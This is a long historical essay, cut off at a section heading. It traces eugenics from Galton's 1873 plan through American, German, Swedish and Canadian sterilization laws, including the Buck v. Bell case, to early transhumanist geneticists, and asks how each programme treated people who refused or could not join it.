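# Eugenics, Transhumanism and AI: What the History Says About People Who Decline Enhancement

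## What eugenics and enhancement are, and how to compare them

Eugenics is the project of improving a population's inherited qualities by influencing who has children or which children are born. The English scientist Francis Galton named it in 1883, and from roughly 1900 to 1945 it was a worldwide movement with its own societies, journals and laws. Transhumanism is the newer view that people should be free to use technology to exceed present human limits, and would be wise to do so. Some critics, including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, argue that transhumanism inherited ideas from eugenics and passed them on to parts of the AI industry. Gebru and Torres make this case under the acronym TESCREAL.

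One way to test the claim is to look at how a movement's members talk about and treat the people left out of its programme. Any programme of human improvement leaves some people out, because they refuse, are excluded or cannot pay. What the members say about these people and do to them is evidence about the members' values, and it is easier to check than their hopes for the future.

### Eugenics, positive and negative

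In 1883, Galton defined eugenics as "the science of improving stock" (quoted in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). He included every influence that would help "the more suitable races or strains of blood" to prevail over the less suitable, so the definition already divides people into two kinds. In *Eugenics*, a London lecture, Galton (1904) put the aim more mildly, saying that the "useful classes" should contribute more than their share to the next generation.

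Positive eugenics means encouraging births among people whom eugenicists judge superior, and negative eugenics means preventing births among those they judge inferior. The philosopher Robert Wilson, in *Eugenics*, traces both terms to the obstetrician Caleb Saleeby, who wrote in 1909 of encouraging "the parenthood of the worthy" and discouraging that of the unworthy. He classed deaf people, the "feeble-minded", the insane and criminals as unworthy.

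One example of the positive kind is the "Fitter Family" contests at American county fairs, where families competed for prizes much as farmers' livestock did, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eugenics* (2014). Forced sterilization is the plainest example of the negative kind. Indiana enacted the first effective law in 1907, and by the mid-1930s more than 30 American states had compulsory sterilization laws. Germany passed its own in 1933 and, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, sterilized about 400,000 people with disabilities before the Second World War began.

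Wilson warns against equating "positive" eugenics with voluntary and "negative" with forced. A government can pursue negative eugenics through education alone, and Saleeby himself put a good deal of weight on education. The two forms also tend to occur together. A rule that only people with some trait may have children also bars everyone else from having them, and a parent who selects for blue eyes selects against brown ones. So even a programme of prizes and encouragement leaves some people out, whether or not anybody names them.

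### Enhancement and the edge of medicine

Human enhancement means using technology to raise human abilities beyond what health requires. A doctor who prescribes growth hormone to a child with a diagnosed hormone deficiency is treating that child, but prescribing the same drug to a healthy child whose parents want more height is enhancement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) stresses that, strictly speaking, "enhancement" describes a use of a technology rather than a kind of technology.

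People have long disputed where treatment stops and enhancement starts. One proposal defines treatment as whatever the medical profession's standards endorse. But doctors have always been good at turning new problems into medical ones, so what counts as treatment would change each time they did.

A second proposal defines treatment as restoring normal function, meaning what is typical for people of the same age and sex, and counts anything above that as enhancement. Vaccines are hard to classify this way because they can raise a healthy body's resistance above its normal level, yet hardly anyone regards vaccination as outside medicine. Scholars of disability have a different objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on enhancement illustrates it with the question of whether designers should make powered wheelchairs stop at the distance where a walking person would tire, so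 that the user gets no more than normal function.

The third proposal defines treatment as care for a diagnosable disease. Vaccines count as treatment under this definition because they target diseases. But people can coin new diagnoses fairly easily, and most drugs with enhancing uses will reach the market as treatments. A drug approved for a neurological disease will attract healthy people whose memory is fading with age, and doctors can prescribe it to them "off-label", meaning for a purpose the regulator did not approve.

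None of the three gives a fixed line between treatment and enhancement, which matters for anyone who declines an enhancement. Most people react differently to a patient who refuses treatment than to a healthy person who passes up an improvement. If doctors come to diagnose ordinary forgetfulness in old age as a disease, someone who was declining an enhancement will be refusing medical care, even though nothing about that person has changed.

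### Transhumanism

Transhumanists want to go well past such modest cases. In *The Transhumanist FAQ*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) defined transhumanism as a movement whose members think it possible and desirable to use reason for "fundamentally improving the human condition", above all by making technologies widely available that end ageing and greatly raise intellectual, physical and psychological capacities. For example, a transhumanist wants to stop the ageing that brings on an old patient's heart disease, whereas an ordinary physician treats the disease. Bostrom thought it likely that anyone who lived an indefinitely long, healthy and active life, and kept gathering memories and skills, would in time become posthuman, meaning a being whose abilities far exceed those of any present human.

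In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, the philosopher Max More gives an earlier definition of his own, from 1990, in which he wrote of continuing and accelerating "the evolution of intelligent life beyond its currently human form". Bostrom's definition centres on human beings and their condition, while More's centres on intelligent life, which could advance even if many particular people stayed where they were. The two men may well have agreed about practice, and More presents the definitions as largely in agreement. But Bostrom's is more reassuring to a reader who wants to know what becomes of the unenhanced.

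Bostrom also wrote that some people may forgo enhancement for any number of reasons, and that transhumanists seek a world in which people may "choose to remain unenhanced or choose to be enhanced" and others respect their choice.

### People with no choice, people who refuse and people who cannot pay

The term "the unenhanced" covers everyone without an enhancement, and people lack one for very different reasons. Writers on this subject often treat them as one group anyway.

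Officials judged some people unfit, including the 400,000 sterilized Germans, and gave them no choice. Declining requires an offer, and most victims of eugenic laws never had one. The operation did not improve them either. Eugenicists meant it to benefit a future population that would not include the patients' children. The nearest eugenic counterpart to a person who declines enhancement is someone whom eugenicists judged fit and who stayed childless anyway.

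An offer can also be one in name only. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on eugenics notes that American judges and states have in some cases offered women long-acting contraception, such as the implant Norplant, as a condition of probation or of continued welfare payments. A woman could refuse, but she would then face prison or lose her income. Declining means little unless a person can do it without losing something they were otherwise entitled to.

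People who refuse a real offer are a different group, and a recent sports event provides an unusually clear example. At the Enhanced Games, in Las Vegas on May 24, 2026, athletes could openly take performance-enhancing drugs. A giant screen showed that 90.5% were taking testosterone esters and 78.6% human growth hormone, according to the Irish Examiner's *'Enhanced Games' sees just one world record broken*. Those figures equal 38 and 33 of the 42 competitors. Three athletes who said they took nothing still won their events, Front Office Sports reported in *Clean Athletes Stole the Show at the Enhanced Games* (2026). Fred Kerley and Tristan Evelyn won the men's and women's 100 metres, Hunter Armstrong won the 50-metre backstroke, and each received the $250,000 first prize.

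Those three declined in the full sense, because they could have taken the drugs, chose not to, and were still allowed by the organisers to compete for the same money. It is an easy case, though, since no one's rights or livelihood outside the event depended on the result. The evidence that they abstained is also only their own word. In *We watched the first Enhanced Games live in Las Vegas*, the sports researchers Dowling and Thurston (2026) judged the event closer to a marketing campaign for the organisers' telehealth and longevity products than to a sporting competition.

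Other people would accept enhancement but cannot pay for it. A couple who want to test their embryos but cannot afford IVF have not refused anything. Critics of enhancement fear that whole classes could form this way, with a "genobility" above and the "genpoor" below. A promise to respect people's choices does not help this couple, because they never had a choice to make. Bostrom saw the problem, and in response he mentioned public services, including genetic enhancements covered by social security.

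### Four questions

We can compare programmes that have little in common, such as a 1933 sterilization law and a 2026 fertility clinic, by asking four questions about each.

1. Who decides?
2. By what means?
3. What counts as better?
4. What standing do people outside the programme have?

The first three questions come from the debate over liberal eugenics, the view that parents, not the state, may choose their children's genetic traits. Its advocates say it differs from the old eugenics on these points because parents decide, no one compels them, and they may follow whatever values they hold. They also say the science is better now. The fourth question is needed because a programme could do well on the first three and still leave the people outside it with very little.

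The usual contrast between the state and the individual is too simple to describe who decides. When parents choose an embryo, the decision is private, but the person it shapes has no say in it. Parents who decline to choose one are also deciding partly on someone else's behalf.

Nearly everyone now agrees that force is wrong as a means, but other means are harder to judge. Galton expected social disfavour to prevent most eugenically unsuitable marriages without any law. Bostrom condemned the coercion of the old eugenics and thought that states might subsidise genetic counselling and genetic therapies without imposing them. Disfavour and subsidy both leave a person free to refuse, but they make refusing less attractive.

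People who list the traits they consider better have rarely thought their choices controversial. Galton listed health, energy, ability, manliness and courteous disposition, and thought that only "cranks" would object. North American legislators instead listed traits they wanted to eliminate, and about 70% of those in their sterilization laws concerned cognitive ability or mental health. Bostrom drew a more useful distinction between traits that are good to have whatever anyone else has, such as health and clear thinking, and traits that are mostly "positional", such as height, which help one person by putting others behind. He wanted less emphasis on positional traits. The distinction matters for people who decline enhancement because other people's positional enhancements leave them worse off, even though nothing has been done to them directly.

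Standing is partly a matter of law and partly of moral status, which makes a being's interests count morally and gives it rights. On paper, the transhumanist record is good. *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998) favours wide personal choice about enhancement, and the version that the organisation Humanity+ adopted in 2009 calls for concern for the "interests and dignity of all people". But people who have a right to refuse enhancement may still be thought less of for refusing. Bostrom wrote that one can argue that parents have a moral responsibility to use safe and effective genetic selection, and that this was a matter for conscience and not for law. On that argument, a parent who declines keeps every legal right but may still be doing wrong. Statements of principle also need checking against conduct, since Galton too promised that eugenics would do "kindly"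 what nature does ruthlessly.

### Three kinds of continuity

A writer who claims that transhumanism continues eugenics may have any of three things in mind, and they call for different evidence.

Descent means that the same people, institutions or texts carry on. After 1945, for example, the American Eugenics Society changed its name to the Society for the Study of Social Biology. Membership lists and archives can be used to trace such links. Two groups can also share premises without ever having met. Plato recommended state-run mating to strengthen the guardian class of his ideal city more than two thousand years before Galton. Today's advocates of liberal eugenics accept that they share one of the old movement's aims, improving offspring, and they defend it as worthy. Practices can also have similar effects without descent or shared premises. Studies cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia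 of Philosophy entry on eugenics suggest that 80 to 90% of parents end a pregnancy when a prenatal test identifies certain disorders. A eugenicist of the 1920s would have welcomed that result, although no law requires it and most of these parents are presumably thinking of their own family.

A practice can descend from eugenics, share its premise or have the same effect, and any one of these can be true without the others. Imagine a clinic that offers a prenatal test. If an old eugenics society founded it, but the present staff reject everything the founders believed and patients use the results only to prepare for a child's arrival, the clinic shares only the descent. If the founders have no link to any eugenicist and never attract a patient, but privately hope to raise the quality of the population, it shares only the premise. If the staff have neither the link nor the hope, but nine in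 ten patients who get a positive result end the pregnancy, it shares only the effect.

Descent is the weakest of the three as evidence of what people value, since people often abandon their predecessors' beliefs. Shared premises are direct evidence, provided they include a premise that caused the damage and not merely the wish for healthy children. Effects reveal little about motives, but they matter most to people outside the programme, who have to live with the outcome whatever its planners intended.

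## 1865 to 1945: Galton's plan, the sterilization laws and people who refused

In January 1873, ten years before he coined the word "eugenics", Galton published a plan for it, *Hereditary Improvement*, which included a forecast of what would happen to people outside the plan. He had first explored the idea in an 1865 essay, where he imagined a utopia with competitive examinations for young men and women and public money for the marriages that promised the best children. By 1873 he wanted something practical. He promised a system "perfectly in accordance with the moral sense of the present time", by which he meant that it would work without force.

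### The plan of 1873, step by step

Galton thought modern life was lowering the hereditary quality of the British. He argued that towns drew in abler people, who then left few descendants. He had compared 1,000 families of factory workers in Coventry with 1,000 families of farm labourers nearby, and found that the factory workers had little more than half as many adult grandchildren. He also thought inherited wealth made things worse, because it let people marry well whatever their personal qualities.

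Galton wanted to raise the average person to what was then the average of the best quarter. He believed he had seen that quarter aboard the *St. Vincent*, a naval training ship at Portsmouth that accepted about one applicant in three or four. The 750 boys impressed him with their hearty manner and muscular build. By contrast, he judged from the French army's medical records for 1859 that a quarter of young Frenchmen were hereditarily unfit for active life. Neither example separates heredity from food, schooling and luck. Galton knew these mattered, but he thought "race" mattered far more.

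Galton's plan begins with a society that would collect family histories, measurements and photographs of perhaps a thousand or more people in each district, with help from schoolmasters, ministers, doctors and employers. Galton wanted this work done quietly to avoid arousing prejudice. Later, examiners would weigh, measure and appraise every schoolboy and enter the most promising on a local register.

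The society would then vouch for the registered families, so that a young man on the register could find work and a home sooner and marry earlier. Galton expected helping these families to become a popular kind of charity, and a healthier one than helping paupers, which he thought demoralised them. He pictured 300,000 names in the registers after two generations, about 1% of the British people. Landowners would compete for registered tenants, and experts would hand out diplomas amounting to "a patent of natural nobility".

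The next step in Galton's plan was to form a caste. The experts would tell registered young people that if they married one another, their children would be better than other people's, and that it would be "base to ally themselves with inferior breeds". Galton thought they would believe this because young people are easily persuaded that they are remarkable.

Galton ruled out forcing anyone's choice of husband or wife. He wrote that most people would yield to social pressure, and that it would be "a trifling matter" if "a small percentage refuse obedience". These few are the closest the essay comes to people who decline an offered improvement. Galton tolerated them because a few refusals would not change the overall result. He did not say that they had a right to refuse, and the word "obedience" suggests a duty even though compliance was voluntary.

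Galton also considered what might happen if other people resented the caste. Trade unions might drive its members out of the workshops, and they would then settle together in the countryside. In these colonies, rules encouraging the more gifted to marry early and discouraging the less gifted would gradually gain almost the force of religion. Members would exclude outsiders from their sickness clubs and building societies because less healthy or less capable people would be a burden. Their interests, he wrote, would often be hostile to other people's. If the persecution became unreasonable, they could emigrate and found a new state.

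Up to this point the plan needed no public money or law. Galton then supposed that Parliament, under the caste's growing influence, might limit inheritance where the heirs lacked natural gifts. The gifted would multiply, and the "non-gifted" would "decay out of the land" wherever the two competed, as "inferior races always disappear before superior ones". He expected this to happen "with little severity". But he had already described the native peoples of North America, Tasmania and other regions as "entirely swept away in the short space of three centuries", in a chapter of his 1869 book *Hereditary Genius* reprinted in Theories of Race's *Francis Galton*.

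On page 129, Galton wrote that he saw no reason why the gifted, once in power, should not treat the rest of their compatriots "with all kindness, so long as they maintained celibacy". But if these people went on having children whom the caste considered inferior, the time might come when they would be regarded as "enemies to the State" and would "have forfeited all claims to kindness".

Galton presented this as a forecast, writing that "it is easy to believe the time may come". A defender could fairly say that he was predicting other people's anger rather than endorsing it. But he did not object to it, and earlier in the essay he had told intelligent people that they had something like a religious duty to go where Nature was pushing them. He had also suggested that people of feeble constitution could "show mercy to their kind" by staying celibate. On either reading, the caste's treatment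 of an outsider depends on whether that person has children.

### From forecast to recommendation

Galton's later writings make the charitable reading harder to defend. His biographer and disciple Karl Pearson, in *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, complained of "superficial critics" who accused Galton of wanting Spartan methods. Pearson described the policy as creating a superior caste and encouraging its members to marry early and have many children. This description reflects Galton's priorities. In a 1901 lecture, reprinted in *Essays in Eugenics* (1909), Galton called raising the output of the best stock "far more important" than repressing the worst, and proposed diplomas, dowries and healthy homes for selected couples.

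In the same lecture, Galton reported with approval the view that the country should segregate habitual criminals "under merciful surveillance" and deny them any opportunity to have children. He went further in *Memories of My Life* (1908), this time stating his own view. He wanted "stern compulsion" to stop people seriously afflicted by lunacy, feeble-mindedness, habitual criminality or pauperism from freely having children. He still opposed compulsory marriage, but he now recommended compulsion against people he considered unfit, including the very poor.

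Around 1910 Galton put the whole system into a novel, *Kantsaywhere*, hoping to bring his theories to a wider audience, according to the Wellcome Collection's *The Eugenic College of Kantsaywhere*. The hero arrives in a colony of 10,000 people and must take an examination in his heritable qualities. Only parts of the novel survive, and Pearson printed them in a chapter headed *Eugenics as a Creed and the Last Decade of Galton's Life*. In them, anyone whom the examiners refuse a Pass certificate is "unfit to have any offspring at all". A second-class certificate allows its holder to have children, with reservations.

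A Bureau looks after those who fail and makes their lives as pleasant as possible, "so long as they propagated no children". If they do have children, it treats them with "sharp severity". The "very inferior" live in labour colonies, where they must work hard and remain celibate. This is the same bargain as in 1873, but now officials enforce it. Galton meant the colony as a whole to be an attractive place. When a couple with the College's highest approval have a deformed child, their friends blame no one and sympathise with the family. They want nobody to discourage the child in any way, except that it must never marry.

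The College also owns almost all the land in Kantsaywhere. *Life and Letters of Francis Galton* records that the College's founder forbade it to spend any of his income on "the naturally feeble", and that other charities may help them only if the College does not disapprove. A resident who resisted the examiners would therefore be resisting their landlord, and Galton seems not to have thought this a problem. In his preface to the 1909 essays, he had named popular opinion as the main power behind eugenics and remarked that people absorb popular opinion so thoroughly that they mistake its dictates for their own ideas.

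### Laws for people already in custody

American legislators started with people the state had already locked up. The Indiana General Assembly's *Indiana Sterilization Law* (1907) required each state institution for "confirmed criminals, idiots, rapists, and imbeciles" to appoint two surgeons. The surgeons and the chief physician examined inmates the staff had recommended. If they and the managers thought "procreation is inadvisable" and saw no likelihood of mental improvement, the surgeons could operate. The act made no provision for notice, a hearing or an appeal, and does not contain the word "consent."

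The physician Harry Sharp began sterilizing inmates of the Indiana State Reformatory before the state's 1907 law allowed it. He claimed to have sterilized around 500 between 1899 and 1909, according to the Indiana Historical Bureau's *1907 Indiana Eugenics Law* (2007). A new governor, Thomas Marshall, halted the operations in 1909. The state's supreme court struck down the 1907 law in 1921 for denying due process, and in 1927 the legislature passed another that let inmates appeal to the courts.

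The Indiana Historical Bureau puts the number of people sterilized in the state at about 2,500, but warns that institutions kept records in different ways. One count, covering the period from a 1931 law to May 1934, gives the ages of 141 of them, 88 of whom were between 6 and 15. The youngest could not have given informed consent, whatever appeals the law allowed.

Thirty-two US states sterilized more than 60,000 people, according to *Victims of eugenic sterilisation in Utah*. California sterilized about 20,000 of them, more than any other state, under laws that began in 1909 and did not require the inmate's consent. *Racialization and Reproduction*, a study of Asian immigrants in the California programme, reports that relatives committed some inmates, juvenile officials and reform schools sent others, and a few committed themselves. Nobody could leave until the authorities discharged them.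 Staff often asked relatives to sign a consent form anyway, and at the Sonoma State Home the superintendent commonly made sterilization a condition of discharge.

### Carrie Buck

Virginia's 1924 law was much more careful than Indiana's because of a lawsuit. Albert Priddy, superintendent of the state's Colony for Epileptics and Feeble-Minded, had been sterilizing women while treating what he called pelvic disorders, according to Encyclopedia Virginia's *Buck v. Bell (1927)*. Many were about to be paroled, and for some the operation was a condition of release. By the end of 1916 he had sterilized twenty women, and he did not immediately tell all of them that they could no longer have children.

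In 1917 George Mallory sued the colony for $5,000 over the detention and sterilization of his wife, Willie, saying she had been operated on against her will. The jury accepted Priddy's claim that the surgery was medically necessary. On appeal, the state's highest court upheld the verdict but freed the family members the colony still held. Priddy became more cautious, and the lawyer Aubrey Strode drafted a sterilization law meant to survive a legal challenge.

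Priddy chose Carrie Buck to test the law. She had lived with foster parents from the age of three, and in 1923 she became pregnant after, by her account, their nephew raped her. The foster parents took the pregnancy as proof that she was promiscuous and therefore feeble-minded, and asked a court to commit her. The court did so in January 1924. She gave birth in March, and the foster parents kept the baby. In June she entered the colony, where her mother was already an inmate.

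Under the statute, as Holmes (1927) describes it in *Buck v. Bell*, the superintendent petitions the colony's board and serves notice on the inmate and her guardian. The inmate may attend the hearing. The board keeps a written record and makes an order. Either side can then appeal to the county's Circuit Court, and after that ask the state's Supreme Court of Appeals to hear the case. No step requires the inmate's agreement, so Buck could contest the operation but could not prevent it by refusal alone.

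Priddy arranged even the legal challenge to Buck's sterilization. In September 1924 the board approved sixteen people for sterilization, and Priddy suspended every order except Buck's. Her state-appointed guardian then appealed because Priddy wanted him to. Her lawyer was Irving Whitehead, a supporter of sterilization who had served on the colony's board. Priddy had assigned him the case, according to the online exhibition *Buck v Bell*.

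At the trial in November 1924, Strode called a nurse, three teachers and several other local witnesses. Only two of them had met Buck. A social worker said that Buck's baby "had a look about it that is not quite normal". A eugenics researcher who had spent one day with the family found "a defective strain". Priddy said that after surgery Buck could leave, work and marry. Whitehead called no witnesses. A University of Virginia exhibit describes his defence as so weak that it almost guaranteed the law would stand.

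Buck's lawyer made one good argument to the Supreme Court: that the state might want "to rid itself of those citizens deemed undesirable according to its standards". The justices ruled against Buck eight to one on May 2, 1927. In the majority opinion, Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. called sterilization a lesser sacrifice than the lives that the nation asks of its best citizens in war, and one "often not felt to be such by those concerned". He compared it to compulsory vaccination, citing a 1905 case in which Henning Jacobson was fined five dollars for refusing a smallpox vaccine, but Buck did not have the option of paying a fine instead of being sterilized.

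The colony's new superintendent, John Bell, sterilized Carrie on October 19, 1927, and released her about a month later. Historians have since found no evidence that she or her daughter, Vivian, had any mental illness. Vivian made her school's honour roll in 1931 and died the next year, aged eight. The colony sterilized Carrie's sister Doris in January 1928 without telling her, so she had no chance to refuse. For decades she believed that the surgeons had taken out her appendix.

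The decision led to many more sterilizations. American states sterilized 8,515 people between 1907 and 1927 and almost 28,000 in the following decade, according to Encyclopedia Virginia. Virginia alone sterilized about 8,300 people between 1927 and 1972.

### Germany, Sweden and Alberta

Germany's sterilization law of July 1933 took effect in January 1934 and applied to people living outside institutions as well as those in them. It covered schizophrenia, epilepsy, hereditary blindness and deafness, "congenital feeble-mindedness", severe alcoholism and several other conditions. People could apply for their own sterilization, but public health doctors and the heads of hospitals and prisons could also apply to have them sterilized. A hereditary health court of one judge and two doctors decided each case in private by majority vote, and a higher court heard appeals.

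Under the law, once a court's order became final, doctors had to operate even against the person's will, unless that person alone had made the application. The official doctor could call in the police, and the law permitted direct force where other measures failed. An order of December 1933 let people avoid the operation if they entered a closed institution at their own expense and stayed there for as long as they might have children.

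The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science places about 400,000 of these operations before the war, though historians more often give that figure for the whole period from 1934 to 1945. *Mentally ill citizens as victims of violation of physical integrity and extermination* traces 49 psychiatric patients in the city of Bochum who came before the sterilization authorities and whom the regime later persecuted under its "euthanasia" programme. Records confirm that 40 of them were sterilized: 27 men, with an average age of 28, and 13 women, with an average age of 32. About half the cases were diagnosed as schizophrenia and 30% as congenital feeble-mindedness. Sterilization did not protect these patients from later persecution, although Galton had expected a eugenic state to treat people kindly if they had no children.

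Sweden was a democracy whose Social Democratic government was building a welfare state. Its first sterilization law took effect in 1935 and, as *Suitable Sweden* notes, allowed operations without consent. This applied to people the authorities thought incapable of consenting. Under a second law, in 1941, anyone judged capable had to agree, and officials could not use physical force. But they might tell a woman that she could leave an institution, have an abortion or receive certain benefits only if she applied for sterilization.

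Swedish doctors sterilized about 63,000 people between 1935 and 1975, most of them women. In 2000 a government commission estimated that about 21,000 of those operations were forced, and that officials had pressured about 6,000 more people into applying "voluntarily". The commission reconstructed these figures from old files, and the line between the two groups is uncertain because in many files the patient's signature looks the same either way.

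The Canadian province of Alberta passed a sterilization law in 1928 that required the patient's consent, or that of a relative or guardian if the patient could not give it. In 1937 the legislature removed that requirement for people whom doctors classed as "mentally defective", but other psychiatric patients still had to consent. By the time the province repealed the law in 1972, its Eugenics Board had approved about 4,700 sterilizations, but surgeons had carried out only about 2,800. Refused consent explains at least part of the gap, so refusal could prevent a sterilization when the law required consent.

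*Forced sterilization of women as discrimination* lists Norway, Finland, Switzerland, Japan and several other countries that had laws for coerced or forced sterilization between the 1930s and the 1980s.

### Who resisted, and what it achieved

Religious objections began early. Soon after Indiana passed its law, Sharp attacked "certain religionists" for teaching that marriages are made in heaven and that procreation is divine, teachings he called "the most damnable of heresies". Some geneticists also criticised the science behind the laws, but the first real defeats for sterilization came from governors and judges.

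In New York, a 1912 law required a court to review each proposed sterilization. *The Trial of Frank Osborn*, a reprint from the eugenicist Harry Laughlin's survey of the litigation, records that the state's board of examiners first acted in the spring of 1915. By September, Frank Osborn's suit against the board was in court. A judge struck down the law in 1918, before it had done much harm.

Osborn and the Mallorys gained something for themselves, but victories like theirs could also lead to laws that were harder to overturn. When judges objected to missing safeguards, such as hearings and appeals, legislators could add them, as Indiana did in 1927. Virginia adopted elaborate hearings for a similar reason, since Priddy wanted protection from more lawsuits like George Mallory's. In 1942, in *Skinner v. Oklahoma*, the Supreme Court outlawed sterilization as a punishment. It left *Buck v. Bell*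 standing because Virginia had been careful to say that its sterilizations were not punishment.

Catholics had a more basic objection, which no safeguard could meet. On December 31, 1930, in the encyclical *Casti connubii*, Pope Pius XI condemned those who "put eugenics before aims of a higher order". The effect of Catholic opposition varied with each country's politics. Hitler's cabinet approved its sterilization law on July 14, 1933, but, evidently to manage Catholic objections, published it only after signing a treaty with the Vatican on July 20.

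Opponents of sterilization laws succeeded in Britain, where Galton's theories began. The historian Larson contrasts this with North America and northern Europe, where such laws were common. Parliament still restricted who could have children. The Mental Deficiency Act of 1913 let officials detain people they classed as feeble-minded and keep the sexes apart, which also prevented births.

The writer G. K. Chesterton opposed eugenics before the First World War and published *Eugenics and Other Evils* in 1922, shortly before he became a Catholic. He wrote that his criticism of eugenics had grown into a criticism of "a modern craze for scientific officialism and strict social organization". The philosopher Bertrand Russell opposed eugenics less consistently. In 1929 he warned that some American states had let moral disapproval "masquerade in the guise of science", but he did not rule out wider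 sterilization once scientists knew more.

In July 1931 the Labour MP Archibald Church asked the House of Commons for permission to introduce a bill on voluntary sterilization. Members refused by 167 votes to 89, after Hyacinth Morgan, a Catholic doctor and fellow Labour MP, spoke against it. The government then appointed a committee under Sir Laurence Brock, a senior official in mental health administration. In its report of January 1934, the committee rejected compulsion but unanimously recommended legalizing voluntary sterilization for people with mental disorders or "defects" and for people likely to pass on serious hereditary conditions.

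No government introduced the bill. The Catholic Church opposed it, and many in the labour movement suspected that a measure for the "unfit" would fall mainly on the poor. The timing was also bad, because the German law had come into force that same month. How much each of these mattered is hard to say. The British opponents did not accept that calling sterilization "voluntary" was enough to justify the bill, and what happened in Sweden suggests they had reason to doubt it.

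### Consent from people who cannot leave

In Sweden and elsewhere, women with several children and little access to contraception or abortion sometimes sought sterilization themselves, so not every signature in the files was coerced. But an institution that decided when a person could go home, or whether she could feed her children, could get her to sign even if she didn't want the operation. The form alone therefore doesn't show whether a patient was willing or signed out of fear.

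Overcoming a person's refusal can take little force. When a teenage boy at the Utah State Training School learned in the 1970s that staff had scheduled him for sterilization, he objected violently because he wanted to have children. *Victims of eugenic sterilisation in Utah* reports that he resigned himself to the operation over time. Someone who first met him by then might have recorded a cooperative patient.

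Financial pressure, like confinement, can push people to agree to sterilization. In a Peruvian programme in the 1990s, officials relied on signed authorizations. *How law legitimized and later recharacterized forced sterilization in Peru* reports that the country's Ombudsman interviewed 56 women, and 35 said they had signed one. Two of them had signed after the operation, and six had signed under pressure or without knowing exactly what the document was. In a separate complaint to a United Nations committee, a woman said officials had asked her to sign in order to receive food for her children.

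Consent is also more credible when the people asking for it don't benefit from getting it, but the institutions that ran these programmes usually did. Holmes cited as a benefit of the Virginia law that releasing sterilized inmates would "open the asylum to others". *Controlling Reproduction and Disrupting Family Formation* recounts that doctors sterilized at least 144 women in California's prisons without proper informed consent between 2005 and 2012, long after the state had abandoned its eugenic laws. One of the prison doctors defended the cost as small "compared to what you save in welfare paying for these unwanted children".

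## 1924 to 1962: Biologists imagine a remade species and name transhumanism

While American states were still sterilizing thousands of people, some geneticists were working out how little sterilization could change a population. Eugenicists blamed many of the conditions they feared on recessive genes. A person has a recessive condition only if they inherit the variant responsible from both parents. Someone with one copy is healthy and can pass it on without knowing.

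### The arithmetic of sterilization

Let q be the variant's share of all copies of the gene in a population. If people choose their partners without regard to it, a fraction q² of them have the condition and a fraction 2q(1 − q) are healthy carriers. Now suppose a government sterilizes every affected person before they have children. The variant then reaches the next generation only through carriers, and its share falls from q to q / (1 + q). After n generations of this it is

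q(n) = q(0) / (1 + n q(0))

where q(0) is the share at the start.

If 1 person in 10,000 has the condition, q(0) is 0.01. Halving it takes 100 generations, because 1 + (100 × 0.01) = 2. At 25 years to a generation, that means sterilizing every affected person for 2,500 years. The number of cases halves sooner, in about 41 generations, but that still takes about 1,000 years.

It takes so long because nearly all the copies are in healthy people. Among 10,000 people, the one affected person has two copies and 198 carriers have one each. Sterilizing the affected person removes 1% of the copies, and in the 1930s nobody could tell who the carriers were.

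The Cambridge geneticist Reginald Punnett published results of this kind in 1917, but they did not settle the matter. Sterilization reduces a more common condition faster at first. If 1 person in 100 has the condition, sterilizing everyone affected cuts the number of cases by about 17% in one generation. The statistician R. A. Fisher, a committed eugenicist, made this point in 1924 and thought the reduction well worth having. Both men wrongly treated "feeble-mindedness" as if one recessive gene caused it. Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues (2026) stress in *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* that geneticists never agreed about eugenics. Some supported it avidly, some opposed it openly and others kept out of the argument.

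The historian Ingrid Dunér (2025), in *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*, describes other doubts that grew in the following years. Geneticists learned that many genes can affect one trait, and critics attacked "feeble-minded" as a vague label for disorders that often came from deprivation or disease. The Depression also weakened the old theories, because by 1931 too many people were unemployed for anyone to blame it all on bad heredity.

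The zoologist Julian Huxley and people who thought as he did saw the weakness of sterilization as a reason to try something more ambitious rather than give up on eugenics. In *Eugenics and Society*, his 1936 lecture to the Eugenics Society in London, Huxley called dealing with "defectives" under the existing social system "at best a palliative". He wanted a surer way to identify "genetically inferior stocks" and faster reproduction of "superior stocks".

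### Choosing the parents of the next generation

The biologist J. B. S. Haldane had already imagined something more ambitious in *Daedalus*, a 1923 lecture that he published as a book the following year. Part of it is an essay by a fictional student 150 years in the future, describing how ectogenesis, the growing of embryos outside the body, became the usual way to produce children. The student writes that fewer than 30% of English children are born of women, and that a small number of people, selected for their superior qualities, supply the eggs and sperm for the next generation.

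Haldane made fun of eugenicists who wanted officials to choose people's partners, and his story has no need for such officials. Love and sex go on as before, but most people no longer have genetic descendants. Opposition to ectogenesis in the story, including a papal bull, fails. Aldous Huxley, Julian's younger brother, took up the idea of ectogenesis in *Brave New World*.

In *Out of the Night* (1935), which he finished while working in Moscow, the American geneticist Hermann Muller offered a plan that people could have begun at once. As Dunér recounts, Muller called eugenics a "hopelessly perverted movement" full of race and class prejudice. He argued that the gap between rich and poor hid the real hereditary differences between individuals, so nobody could sensibly rank people until that gap had closed. Once it had, women could choose to be artificially inseminated with the sperm of outstanding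 men. Muller presented the book to Stalin and soon afterwards thought it wise to leave for Spain.

Muller's plan did not require anyone to be sterilized. A couple who declined could have a child in the usual way and lose nothing, a choice Carrie Buck did not have. But Muller seems to have thought little about refusal because he expected few people to refuse. He predicted that many women, once free of superstition, would be eager and proud to bear a child of Lenin or Darwin.

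In 1939 an American science news agency asked geneticists how the world's population could be improved most effectively. Muller drafted most of the reply, now known as the Geneticists' Manifesto, and the signatories included Haldane and Julian Huxley. They put social equality first, arguing that nobody could compare people's genetic worth until everyone had roughly equal opportunities. They also called for economic security for parents, an end to race prejudice, and legal access to birth control and abortion. The historian Alison Bashford (2022), in *An Intimate History of Evolution*, describes Huxley as an anti-fascist signatory of a document that opposed Nazi racial dogma.

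The signatories still wanted selection, but they wanted it to be voluntary and conscious, and to favour health, intelligence and fellow feeling. They also hoped people would come to see it as an honour and a privilege, "if not a duty", to have the best possible children, by artificial means where necessary. So a couple could refuse, but their neighbours might well think they had let everyone down. Historians usually call this generation's version of eugenics "reform eugenics".

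### Bernal and the people left on earth

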